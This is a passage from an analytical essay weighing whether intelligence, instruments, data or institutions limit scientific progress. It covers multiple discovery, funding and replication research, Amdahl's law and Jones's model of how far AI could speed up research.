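If equipment and earlier knowledge determine when a discovery happens, different people should often make the same discovery at about the same time. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), including the discovery of sunspots. The telescope appeared in the Netherlands in 1608. By the end of 1611, Thomas Harriot in England, Johannes Fabricius and Christoph Scheiner in Germany, and Galileo in Italy had each seen sunspots through one. If any one of the four had never been born, astronomers would still have learned about sunspots at about the same time.

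The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), which drew on 264 cases of multiple discovery. He argued that even a discovery made by one person would usually have been made by others too, had they not stopped work when they saw the result in print. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) extends this to lucky finds, arguing that they tend to come soon after a new tool appears and that other researchers with the same tool could have made them.

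One of its examples, Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays with a discharge tube, does not fit very well. Physicists had been using such tubes for about twenty years by 1895. Arthur Goodspeed and William Jennings had made an X-ray image by accident in Philadelphia in 1890, without realising what it was.

Price offered a simple model of multiple discovery in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). In his model, a thousand blindfolded people each reach for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, 368 apples have no takers, 368 have one, 184 have two and 61 have three. Merton's cases were close to this, with 179 discoveries made by two people each and 51 by three.

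The same model gives an estimate of what extra researchers would add. The thousand people find 632 apples between them. Two thousand would find about 865, or 37% more for twice the effort. No number of people could find more than the thousand apples on the tree, which is 58% more than the first group found. If the apples stand for the discoveries that existing tools have put within reach, researchers need new tools to keep finding more.

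Price's model leaves out a lot, most importantly differences in ability. A researcher who could see the apples would not waste time on one someone else had already taken, and some apples may be too hard for any of the thousand to recognise. The model's fit with Merton's data is only rough evidence for it, because a historian has to judge which discoveries are similar enough to count as the same.

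Multiple discovery also does not show that what had been missing was an instrument. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, and neither needed equipment. Darwin and Wallace shared an idea, since both had read Thomas Malthus on population before they arrived at natural selection.

### Who invents the instruments

Even if no single scientist was essential, thinking could still be scarce. Sunspots would still have been found if any one of the four men who saw them had been missing, but not if all four and everyone like them had been. Merton himself held that a genius does the work of many ordinary scientists. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, which he shared with about thirty other people. If an AI system could do the same, many discoveries would come sooner, but only those that the available instruments allowed.

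People also have to invent the instruments, and Krauss provides some of the best evidence that ideas for them were scarce. He estimates that six of the ten tools behind the most Nobel Prizes each cost less than $1,000 to develop in 2025 prices, counting materials but not salaries or earlier research. Ernest Lawrence's first working particle accelerator cost about $25 at the time. Kary Mullis developed the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a way of copying DNA, with little more than a test tube, some reagents and a source of heat. Kjell Kleppe and his colleagues had described much the same idea in 1971, more than ten years earlier, but hardly anyone had taken it up.

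Krauss does not think this makes the theorists right. Most of the inventors were practical people who had reached the limits of a tool they were using. Arne Tiselius developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules by moving them through an electric field, because the ultracentrifuge did not separate proteins well enough for biochemists. Ernst Ruska kept refining the lenses of his electron microscope until it worked. An AI without a laboratory could read about such problems but could not test a series of lenses.

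Cheap prototypes are also a poor guide to the cost of the instruments some fields now need. Lawrence could hold his first accelerator in one hand. The Large Hadron Collider, where physicists found the Higgs boson, took about ten years to build, even though its 27-kilometre tunnel already existed.

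## The case that institutions are the limit

Particle physicists in the United States had a design for the Superconducting Super Collider, but they depended on Congress to fund it. Congress cancelled the project in 1993, after the country had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel in Texas. Otherwise, the physicists might have had a bigger machine than the Large Hadron Collider, and sooner.

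People who think institutions limit science see this as an extreme case of a common problem. They think the world already has plenty of clever scientists and good instruments, but that the usual ways of funding research, sharing and checking results, and promoting scientists waste much of both.

### How knowledge spread in the eighteenth century

The historical version of this view comes mainly from Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he asked why inventions before about 1750 usually led to a few improvements and then stalled, while later ones kept leading to more. He thought earlier inventors often knew that something worked but not why, which made it hard to improve. As late as 1810, the French confectioner Nicolas Appert published a way to preserve food by heating it in sealed jars,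 but could not explain why it worked. Louis Pasteur's research on microbes supplied the explanation about fifty years later, and in the 1890s two researchers in Massachusetts used it to work out how long canners had to heat their food.

The people who understood nature and the people who made things were seldom the same, so they needed ways to learn from each other. The eighteenth-century movement that Mokyr calls the "Industrial Enlightenment" provided these through scientific societies, encyclopaedias, public lectures and a habit of publishing discoveries instead of keeping them secret. Bleach is an example. Before chlorine, bleachers left linen out in fields for weeks or months. Carl Wilhelm Scheele, an apothecary in Sweden, made chlorine in 1774. Claude Louis Berthollet, a chemist in Paris, found that it whitened cloth, and published this in 1785. The engineer James Watt heard about it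 from Berthollet and told his father-in-law, who bleached linen near Glasgow.

Not everyone accepts that shared knowledge mattered most. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that Britain industrialised first because its wages were high and its coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour were worth buying there and not elsewhere. France and Sweden took part in the same exchange of ideas but industrialised later. Mokyr replies partly that Britain had more skilled craftsmen. Historians can't easily separate these causes because they have only one Industrial Revolution to study.

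AI should help with the problem Mokyr describes, because a system that has read most of the literature makes it easier to find out what other people know. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, a 2026 essay that applies his ideas to AI, argues that this won't be enough. Amodei's forecast accounts for slow experiments, scarce data and regulation, but not for how scientists organise and share what they learn. The essay calls for open data, rewards for reporting failures and surprises, and better links between researchers and the people who use their work. The point about failures is persuasive because an AI system can't learn from an experiment that nobody wrote up.

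### More papers, but not more progress

Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, yet by the available measures progress has stayed level or slowed. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, call this the "production-progress paradox" in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) and expect AI to widen the gap. They compare tools that help scientists produce papers faster to extra lanes on a highway where a toll booth is causing the queue.

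Narayanan and Kapoor admit that every measure of progress is flawed. One measure comes from Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, who asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades. The scientists rated later discoveries about as important as earlier ones, even though far more people were doing research by then. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the main reason is a shortage of easy discoveries, since new fields keep opening with easy problems to solve.

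People who think institutions are the limit suspect that the large number of papers helps slow progress. A scientist in a small field may read everything, including a stranger's paper with an odd idea, but in a large field she can't, so she mostly reads and cites what everyone else does. Johan Chu and James Evans studied 1.8 billion citations and found that the more papers a field published, the more its citations went to already famous papers, and the less chance a new paper had of joining them.

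Career incentives also favor safe research. Universities can count papers much more easily than they can judge progress, so a young scientist does better with several safe papers than with one risky project that takes years. Peter Higgs said he would not get an academic job today because he would not seem productive enough.

Scientists also have little reason to look for one another's mistakes. Peer reviewers seldom check the code behind a paper. Narayanan and Kapoor report that errors in the use of machine learning have affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Customers will tell a company when its software fails, but a scientist's faulty code may go unnoticed for years.

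Correct results can harm a field if nobody understands them. As a graduate student, the mathematician William Thurston proved the most important theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. His papers were hard to follow, and since mathematicians get credit for proving theorems, newcomers saw little left to gain. Graduate students stopped studying the subject, although Thurston thought many interesting questions remained. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI could have this effect on many fields at once.

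A commenter on the essay objected that it is about AI like the language models of July 2025, whereas the people who predict a century of progress in a decade have very different future systems in mind. This is a fair objection to part of the argument, since a much better system could read every paper in a field, point out the odd one that deserves attention, and explain Thurston's proofs to students. But universities would still have to stop judging researchers by how many papers they publish.

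Chu and Evans also could not enlarge a field to see whether it slowed down, and large fields may be slow because they are old and have run short of good questions. A better test of whether institutions cause the slowdown is whether scientists do better or worse when the rules change.

### What happens when the rules change

*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compares two funders of medical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder in the United States, usually pays for a specific project for three to five years, and a scientist whose project fails may struggle to renew the grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, chooses people instead of projects. At the time, it supported them for five years, usually renewed them at least once, and let them change direction.

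The three economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but mostly relied on NIH grants. They weighted the second group so that its earlier record resembled the first group's. HHMI's scientists went on to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. This is what one would expect if they were taking more risks.

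The 96% figure probably overstates the effect of patient funding alone, because HHMI may be good at spotting people who are about to do well, and it also gives them more money. The figure applies to a small elite, and an average laboratory might use the same freedom less well.

Azoulay and Graff Zivin also studied, with Christian Fons-Rosen, whether eminent scientists hold their fields back. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) compares the specialities of 452 leading life scientists who died while still active with similar specialities whose leading scientists lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published far less on the subject, while papers by other people increased by 8%. Many of these people were new to the subject, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

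Few of the dead scientists had been able to block rivals' grants or papers directly. The economists think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a subject's leader, and that close-knit collaborators could keep outsiders away even after the leader died. But an 8% rise is modest, and a star who deters outsiders can also be a source of ideas for colleagues. In an earlier study of 112 such deaths, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang found that co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

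Applying for money also takes time. In a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of American universities and funders, scientists with federal grants estimated that they spent 44% of their research time on grant requirements such as proposals, reports and approvals. Danielle Herbert and colleagues estimated that Australian researchers spent 550 working years preparing 3,727 proposals for a single funding round in 2012, or about 34 working days per proposal. Only about a fifth succeeded, so researchers spent roughly 170 working days preparing proposals for every grant awarded.

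Some of this work is useful, because writing a proposal forces a scientist to plan and an ethics review protects patients. But even abolishing all of it would give the American scientists only about 80% more time for research. Reforms of this size would be very valuable, but they are unlikely to make science ten times faster.

AI could write a proposal in an afternoon, but if funders award the same number of grants, each scientist may just send in more proposals. In 2025 the NIH limited each researcher to six applications a year after one had submitted more than forty in a single round, which reviewers would have needed weeks to read.

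### How often results hold up

Institutions also decide how carefully anyone checks a result before others build on it. To test how reliable published results are, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies with new data and reported the outcome in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). In the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect, one that chance alone would seldom produce. Only 36% of the repeats found one, and effects across all the repeats averaged half the original size.

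The newest results are a little better. SCORE, a programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), involved 865 researchers and covered subjects from economics to criminology. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's attempts to repeat findings from 164 papers. About 49% held up, meaning the repeat found a significant effect in the same direction. Under other definitions of success, the share ranged from 29% to 75%. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats.

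Laboratory biology has similar problems. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, repeated 50 experiments on cells and animals and judged that 46% of the effects they could score held up. Where the original experiment had found an effect, the median effect in the repeats was 85% smaller. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, in *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2026), obtained valid repeats of 45 experiments. Between 20% and 44% held up, depending on the criterion for replication.

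*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent cancer papers but managed only 50. None of the papers described an experiment in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. For about a third of the experiments, the original researchers gave no help or did not reply. A better reasoner would have had the same trouble, because the missing details, such as how many cells to inject, were in the original researchers' notebooks.

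A failed replication does not prove the original result wrong, since the second laboratory may have made a mistake or used slightly different mice. Tyner and colleagues point out that nobody knows what share of results should replicate, because a field that takes risks on unlikely ideas should expect many false leads.

False leads do damage when people act on them without realising they are false. Errington and colleagues give an example from research on ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves. Earlier studies had reported that more than 100 potential drugs slowed the disease in a kind of mouse. When the ALS Therapy Development Institute retested the drugs in the same kind of mouse, none of them worked. Eight of the drugs also failed in clinical trials, which cost millions of dollars and involved thousands of patients.

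### The arithmetic of false findings

Even careful researchers will publish many false findings if most of the hypotheses they test are false. Suppose a field tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Its tests detect a real effect 80% of the time and give a positive result 5% of the time when there is no effect. The field will then get positive results for 80 of the true hypotheses and 45 of the 900 false ones, so 36% of its 125 positive results will be false.

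The share of positive results that are true depends heavily on p, the share of hypotheses that are true. It equals 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.05(1 − p)).

| Share of hypotheses that are true | True positives per 1,000 tests | False positives per 1,000 tests | Share of positives that are true | The same share after repeating every positive once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% | 84% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% | 97% |
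| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% | Over 99% |

If AI produced better hypotheses than people do, raising the share of true ones from 10% to 50%, the field would make five times as many real discoveries from the same 1,000 tests, and readers could trust nearly all of its positive results.

Hypotheses that are easy to generate but unlikely to be true could do harm. Suppose AI adds 9,000 more, of which only 1% are true, and the field tests them all, perhaps by checking them against data it already has. It now gets about 152 true positives instead of 80, but about 490 false ones instead of 45. If laboratories can still follow up only 125 results, and can't tell which are true, they will be working on about 30 real discoveries instead of 80, even though the field has found more of them.

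Repeating tests is an easy remedy. When only 2% of the hypotheses are true, repeating every positive result takes just 65 extra tests, and the share of positive results that are true rises from 25% to 84% once those that fail the repeat are dropped. Few scientists repeat tests, because journals and employers reward new findings.

A second test with the same power would also discard a fifth of the true findings. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare early cancer research to a diagnostic machine for picking which treatments should go on to trials in patients. They note that nobody has established how often this research rejects a treatment that would have worked. If that happens often, stricter testing could slow medicine down.

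Only about half of the SCORE findings held up, but that rate alone doesn't show whether the fault lies more with researchers' ideas or with their incentives. By the same formula, half of positive results would be true if about 6% of the hypotheses were. Researchers would then mostly be testing bad ideas, which better thinking could fix. But that figure is only right if tests are clean, and real tests seldom are. A researcher who tries several analyses and reports the one that works will find many more effects that do not exist. In a 2011 simulation, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn found that combining four common practices of this kind raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 61%. If the real false-positive rate is 20%, half of the positive results would be true when a fifth of the hypotheses are. The fault would then lie more with the incentives.

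### Reform, private laboratories and automatic checking

People who think intelligence is the limit can reply that institutions are just rules that people can change. Some have changed quickly. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), led by the Institute for Replication, covers 110 recent articles from journals that require authors to share their data and code. Other researchers could reproduce 85% of the published results from these files. The share of papers in these journals that came with such files rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% by 2021. By contrast, data were available for only 24% of the papers in SCORE's broader sample from 2009 to 2018.

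The 85% figure comes from leading journals that enforce their rules, so other journals probably do worse. It measures only whether the same data and code gave the same answer. When the researchers tried other reasonable ways of analysing the data, 72% of the significant results remained significant.

In the early 2000s, many genetics researchers reported links between single genes and common diseases, most of which nobody could confirm. From about 2007, they mostly agreed to accept a link only if chance would produce it less than once in 20 million tests, and they pooled data from thousands of patients to reach that standard. Their findings became much more reliable. The new rules were only part of the cause, because geneticists had first acquired cheap chips that could read hundreds of thousands of positions in a person's DNA.

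Scientists can also bypass institutions. AlphaFold came from a company whose researchers did not have to apply for grants. The Arc Institute, a private laboratory founded in California in 2021, gives its lead scientists eight years of funding to work on whatever they like. During the pandemic, Collison and others set up Fast Grants. Scientists could apply in less than half an hour and usually got an answer within two days. In a survey of recipients, 64% said their project would not have happened without the grant, though recipients may exaggerate how much they needed the money.

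Private laboratories can keep their findings from other scientists, a drawback Mokyr would recognise. The drug companies Bayer and Amgen tried to confirm promising published results and succeeded only 25% and 11% of the time, respectively. According to Errington and colleagues, the companies kept the details confidential and released very little about which studies had failed, so other scientists could not learn from the failures. If most AI-driven research moves into companies, it may go faster inside each company while less of it reaches anyone else.

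AI might also take over much of the checking. SCORE came about partly because an official at DARPA wondered whether AI could predict which studies were trustworthy, and researchers first needed many more repeated studies to test it on (The New York Times, 2026). *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that groups of people predicted with 76% to 78% accuracy which findings would hold up, while none of three automated systems did consistently well. But SCORE began in 2019, so these results are weak evidence about the best AI systems of late 2026.

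AI is better suited to checking calculations. *Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) describes a system that fetches a paper's files, rebuilds the software they need, runs the code and compares the output with the published tables. Xu and Yang applied it to a sample of 384 political science studies. Journals could run such a check on every paper before accepting it. Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome this, and have built tests to encourage developers to make AI agents that can reproduce papers. But they think such tools will help only if journals and funders start to reward people for finding errors.

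No system of this kind could have completed the other 143 cancer experiments from the papers alone, because the papers left out necessary details. It could have flagged those gaps before publication, while the researchers still had their notebooks to hand.

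## How much faster research gets when only part of it speeds up

The cancer project that repeated only 50 of its 193 experiments had money, laboratories and capable scientists. But the original papers left out details that better microscopes could not have supplied.

People who hold the fourth view of what limits science think most research is like this. They see intelligence, equipment, data and institutions as complements, so a shortage of one wastes some of the others. If they are right, a forecaster has to work out how much faster the whole process gets when one part improves enormously, rather than look for a single limit. That speedup depends mainly on the parts that stay the same.

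### Amodei's five limits

Amodei is best known in this debate for his optimism, but his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* also gave it one of its most useful terms, "marginal returns to intelligence". In economics, the marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with everything else fixed. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, so its marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei proposes thinking about intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

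He rejects two extreme answers. One is that a superior intelligence would solve every scientific problem within days, and the other is that it would add very little because data or society already sets the pace. He lists five things that could hold back even millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one.
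- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic. Even a very powerful AI could predict the paths of three bodies orbiting one another only a little further ahead than today's computers can.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, for example.
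- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei considers only the physical laws absolute. He expects the other limits to constrain intelligence at first, but less so over time as it finds ways around them, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces a test on live animals. His list is therefore compatible with both fast and slow progress. A forecaster can use it to decide what to look for, but estimating the speedup also requires knowing how much of the work each limit affects.

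### Amdahl's law

The simplest way to calculate the overall speedup comes from computing. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that adding processors would help less than people hoped, because some parts of a program have to run in sequence. If a fraction f of a job goes s times faster, the whole job goes 1/((1−f)+f/s) times faster.

Suppose a biologist spends 60 days of a 100-day project thinking and 40 days waiting for cells to grow. An AI system that thinks 100 times faster cuts the 60 days to about 14 hours. The project then takes 40.6 days, which is only about 2.5 times faster. A system that thinks 10,000 times faster than the biologist would save less than one more day.

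If thinking took up 90% of the project, the same hundredfold improvement would make the whole project about 9 times faster, and at 99% it would be about 50 times faster. As AI gets faster, its speed soon matters much less than the size of the part that does not speed up. To make research ten times faster, AI has to speed up at least 90% of it.

The law is exact for a fixed list of steps done one after another, but research seldom works that way. If a biologist does 20 of her 60 days of thinking while the cells grow, the project takes 80 days before the speedup and about 40 after it, so the gain falls from 2.5 times to 2. But a better thinker might choose experiments so well that half the waiting becomes unnecessary. The project would then take less than 21 days instead of the original 100, which is nearly five times faster.

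### Jones's model

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, makes a more detailed calculation. He treats research as a long list of tasks and asks how much progress a laboratory gets for its money. His model has four steps.

The first step combines the outputs of the tasks into a rate of progress. If r is the output of a task, this rate is proportional to the average of r^θ over all tasks, raised to the power 1/θ. The exponent θ (theta) sets the kind of average, and therefore how strong the bottlenecks are. In a simple example, two equally important tasks both start with an output of 1, and the output of one then grows.

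| θ | Kind of average | Result when one task rises to 100 | Result when it rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 50.5 | No limit |
| 0 | Geometric | 10 | No limit |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.98 | 2 |
| −3 | Still closer to the weaker task | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Minus infinity | The smaller of the two | 1 | 1 |

Jones assumes that θ is below zero, so weak tasks always limit overall output. Amdahl's law is the case where θ = −1, because the steps' times add up.

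The second step is to divide the tasks between people and machines. People can do every task, and machines can do some share of them. Jones uses "machines" to mean AI as well as microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. A laboratory uses a machine for a task only if it gets more for its money than it would by using a person.

In the third step, Jones combines the quality of all the machines into a single index. The index is another kind of average, and poor machines count heavily in it because θ is negative. In the last step, the laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make as much progress as it can.

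A forecaster can use the model without measuring every machine. If machines became unlimited in ability but took over no new tasks, the gain would depend only on θ and on s, the share of the budget already spent on machines. When θ = −1, progress would become 1/(1−s)² times faster. American and OECD statistics suggest that about a third of research spending goes on things other than staff. With s = 1/3, progress would become 2.25 times faster.

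Even this modest figure overstates AI's effect, because it depends on every microscope and centrifuge becoming infinitely good too. If AI does only half of the machine tasks and the rest of the equipment stays as it is, unlimited intelligence makes progress 1.44 times faster.

Larger gains are possible if machines take over tasks that people do now. Let h be the fraction of today's human tasks that people would still do. With unlimited machine ability, progress speeds up by a factor of (2h/3)^−2. This factor is 4 if machines take over a quarter of the human tasks (h = 0.75), and 225 if they take over 90% (h = 0.1).

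Jones also considers machines that improve by a finite amount. His formula gives the following results if θ = −1 and machines start with half of the tasks and a third of the spending.

| Human tasks that people still do (h) | Machines as good as now | Machines 10 times better | Machines 100 times better | Unlimited ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
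| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 8.1 | 20 | 36 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| 0% | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

Research gets ten times faster only in the lower half of this table. However good the machines are, they cannot produce that gain until they have taken over roughly half of the human tasks. Jones applies this to Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If more than half of what researchers do requires something other than a computer, even millions of geniuses would speed research up less than tenfold. Once machines do most of the work, though, each further task they take over adds a lot to the speedup.

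The figure of 225 is the easiest to misuse, because it also depends on microscopes and accelerators improving without limit. If half of the existing machine tasks stay as they are, the same formula gives about 18, or 36 if there are also no human researchers left. Robots and software could replace every scientist in a laboratory without removing machine tasks such as collecting light with a telescope.

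Jones believes a superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly every task is thinking, but that the gain could be modest in drug development or particle physics. His multiples describe only the initial jump, and the speedup would shrink later if discoveries became harder to make.

Even a small speedup in research could greatly raise living standards over time. Jones calculates that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% a year to 2.6%, living standards would be about 50 times higher in 150 years, rather than about 15 times higher.

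### Moving money and waiting

Jones's 2.25 is higher than the 1.5 that Amdahl's law gives for the same case because Jones lets the laboratory move its money to the work that still takes time. Amdahl's law assumes that when a third of a job takes no time, the other two thirds take as long as before.

Suppose a project takes 36 months, with 24 months of human tasks and 12 months of machine tasks. Infinitely good machines remove the 12 months and make the project 1.5 times faster, which is the speedup given by Amdahl's law. They also free a third of the budget, because when θ = −1 and the laboratory has divided its budget as well as it can, machines take up the same share of spending as of time. The laboratory can use that money to hire 50% more people, which cuts the human tasks from 24 months to 16. The whole project then takes 16 months instead of 36, so it is 2.25 times faster, or 1.5 ×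 1.5.

The laboratory gets the second factor of 1.5 only if more people can finish the work sooner. Extra staff may speed up counting cells under a microscope, but they can't make the cells grow faster. If this kind of waiting takes up half of the 24 months, the extra staff can shorten only the other half, from 12 months to 8. The project then takes 20 months, and the gain is 1.8 times. If waiting takes up all 24 months, the gain is only 1.5 times. The laboratory could spend the spare money on more projects at once and finish more of them each year, but each project would still take two years.

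For this reason, Jones's results are best understood as progress per dollar. His model assumes that doubling a laboratory's budget always doubles its speed of progress. His multiples are therefore too high for forecasting how many years a cure will take when the remaining tasks have to happen in sequence at a speed set by nature.

### Where θ comes from

A small change in θ can change these figures a lot. If θ were −0.5, the 2.25 would become 3.4 and the 225 would become 3,375. If θ were −3, they would become 1.7 and 37.

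Jones mostly uses −1 because of his earlier research with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. Their 2019 paper, *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, covers 24 million research articles and 3.9 million American patents. They gave each scientist or inventor a score based on citations, allowing for the contributions of co-authors, then worked out which kind of average of the members' scores best predicted a team's success. If two authors have scores of 100 and 10, the arithmetic average is 55 and the harmonic average is about 18. Teams usually did about as well as the harmonic average predicted. The best value of θ was negative in every field and close to −1 in the typical field.

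This is good evidence that a weak member holds back a team, but much weaker evidence about machines. Coauthors may share the same tasks, whereas Jones's formula is about different tasks that depend on each other. A famous scientist may also give less attention to a paper she writes with a beginner, which would make the beginner look like more of a bottleneck than he is. And people differ much less from one another than a computer differs from a person doing sums by hand, so an exponent that fits teams may not fit a machine a million times faster at one task.

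Jones has two other arguments for a low θ. One is that in many kinds of research, as in rocket design, a single mistake can ruin the whole result. This implies that θ is zero or negative, but doesn't determine how negative.

Some research tasks have already improved enormously without a matching rise in scientific progress. Jones says that inverting a large matrix for a statistical analysis by hand would take him his whole life, while his computer does it in a minute, but economists have not come to understand the economy millions of times faster. He makes the same point about telescopes and about AlphaFold, which handles only part of the problem of designing drugs.

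The examples show that bottlenecks exist, but we can learn less about θ from them than Jones suggests. Suppose that calculation makes up a tenth of economics research and becomes a million times faster. If nothing else changes, progress goes about 4 times faster when θ = 0 and 1.1 times faster when θ = −1. Both figures are far below a million, and we can't tell which is closer to the truth without knowing how fast economics would have advanced without computers.

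### Writing software and releasing it

Software offers a better test because its tasks are done in sequence and leave records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares developers who had started using an AI tool with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier, and reports the results about half a year after adoption.

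Developers first write lines of code in files. They save related changes together as a "commit", then ask colleagues to review a larger set of changes through a "pull request". Eventually they may publish a new version, or "release". The effects were much smaller at the later stages.

| Stage | Increase from autocomplete | Further increase from agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
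| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

When Demirer and colleagues include a third kind of tool, agents that work on their own, the total increase is about 180% for commits but only about 30% for releases. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because these agents cannot publish releases and so do not count towards the second figure. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

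Programmers may start using a new tool just as they begin a busy project, which would make the tool look better than it is. To check this, the economists ran the same comparison for Docker, a popular tool that does not use AI. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, so busy periods can explain at most a small part of the increase in commits. They could explain a larger share of the much smaller increase in releases. AI also tends to write wordy code, so the line counts probably overstate how much useful work it added.

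Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work people still have to do to review, combine and publish the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This corresponds to an exponent of −3, a stronger bottleneck than Jones's −1. The estimate is rough because it comes only from the autocomplete figures and assumes that every stage works the same way.

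If the estimate is right, even an unlimited supply of code should raise the number of files changed by no more than 59%. Autocomplete stayed under that limit, but the agents that work alongside developers far exceeded it. The economists' explanation is that, besides writing code, these agents edit whole files themselves and help with the next two stages, which removes some of the human work that had limited the gains from autocomplete. As in Jones's model, much of the gain came from automating more of the tasks.

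Getting software to users was harder still. Developers were adding about 100,000 new apps a month to Apple's App Store by April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 before 2025. Yet each month's new apps received no more ratings in total than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The new apps may not have been very good, which would be a bottleneck in making software, or people may have had no time for more apps, which would be a limit on demand instead.

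*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) finds an even weaker link between code and output. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this raises developers' output, measured by the code they contribute online in a quarter, by only 3.6%. If AI had removed 29% of the developers' work, their output would have risen by about 41% under Amdahl's law. Writing those functions was probably a small part of the job, or developers spent much of the time they saved checking them.

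Software releases rose only slightly, even though software seems easier for AI to speed up than almost any other technical work, because it has no cells to grow and few regulators to persuade. This suggests that how quickly AI does a single task can overstate its effect on science. The limit is not permanent, since the effect of Claude Code, one of the agents in the study, grew when its maker introduced a better model in late 2025.

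### When the tasks themselves change

In Eastwood's MIT article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer attributes part of the gap to companies still organising their work as they did before AI. He suggests smaller teams, with more people merging, releasing and maintaining software. Jones's model assumes that laboratories have already shifted their money in this way, so in practice they may take years to get the gains it predicts.

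A more serious objection is that Amdahl's law and Jones's model both assume a fixed list of tasks, while some of the greatest advances remove tasks from the list. Chlorine, for example, removed the need to leave linen in a field for weeks to bleach it. Someone who applied Amdahl's law to bleaching in 1780, before chlorine was used, would have concluded that the process would always take weeks, however much the other steps improved.

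Amodei bases much of his optimism about biology on advances of this kind. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually of a new technique for measuring or changing living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks a large supply of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. As evidence, he points out that the same few people often make several, that many began as small projects with little money, and that some could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a system in bacteria that can cut DNA, but took about 25 more years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

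The example is weaker than it looks. In the 1980s biologists knew only of a strange repeated pattern in bacterial DNA. They began to suspect that it was a defence against viruses in 2005, after they had read the DNA of enough viruses to notice matches with the bacterial DNA, and an experiment confirmed this in 2007. Researchers showed how to use the defence as a programmable tool in 2012. A brilliant AI might have saved most of the five years from 2007 to 2012, but much of the earlier delay was a wait for data. Amodei's figures for the number and importance of major discoveries are also guesses.

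Jones's model can partly account for redesign. If a test on a computer replaces one that a technician used to run on mice, a human task becomes a machine task and h falls. But the model cannot predict how far h will fall, and a forecaster who counts the tasks AI can do today will miss the tasks it makes unnecessary.

New tools can also create new tasks for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall on particle physics, where computers took over an immense amount of calculation. People still do a large share of the important tasks in the field, perhaps partly because new tools create more work for them.

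## Whether people or equipment set the pace in the past

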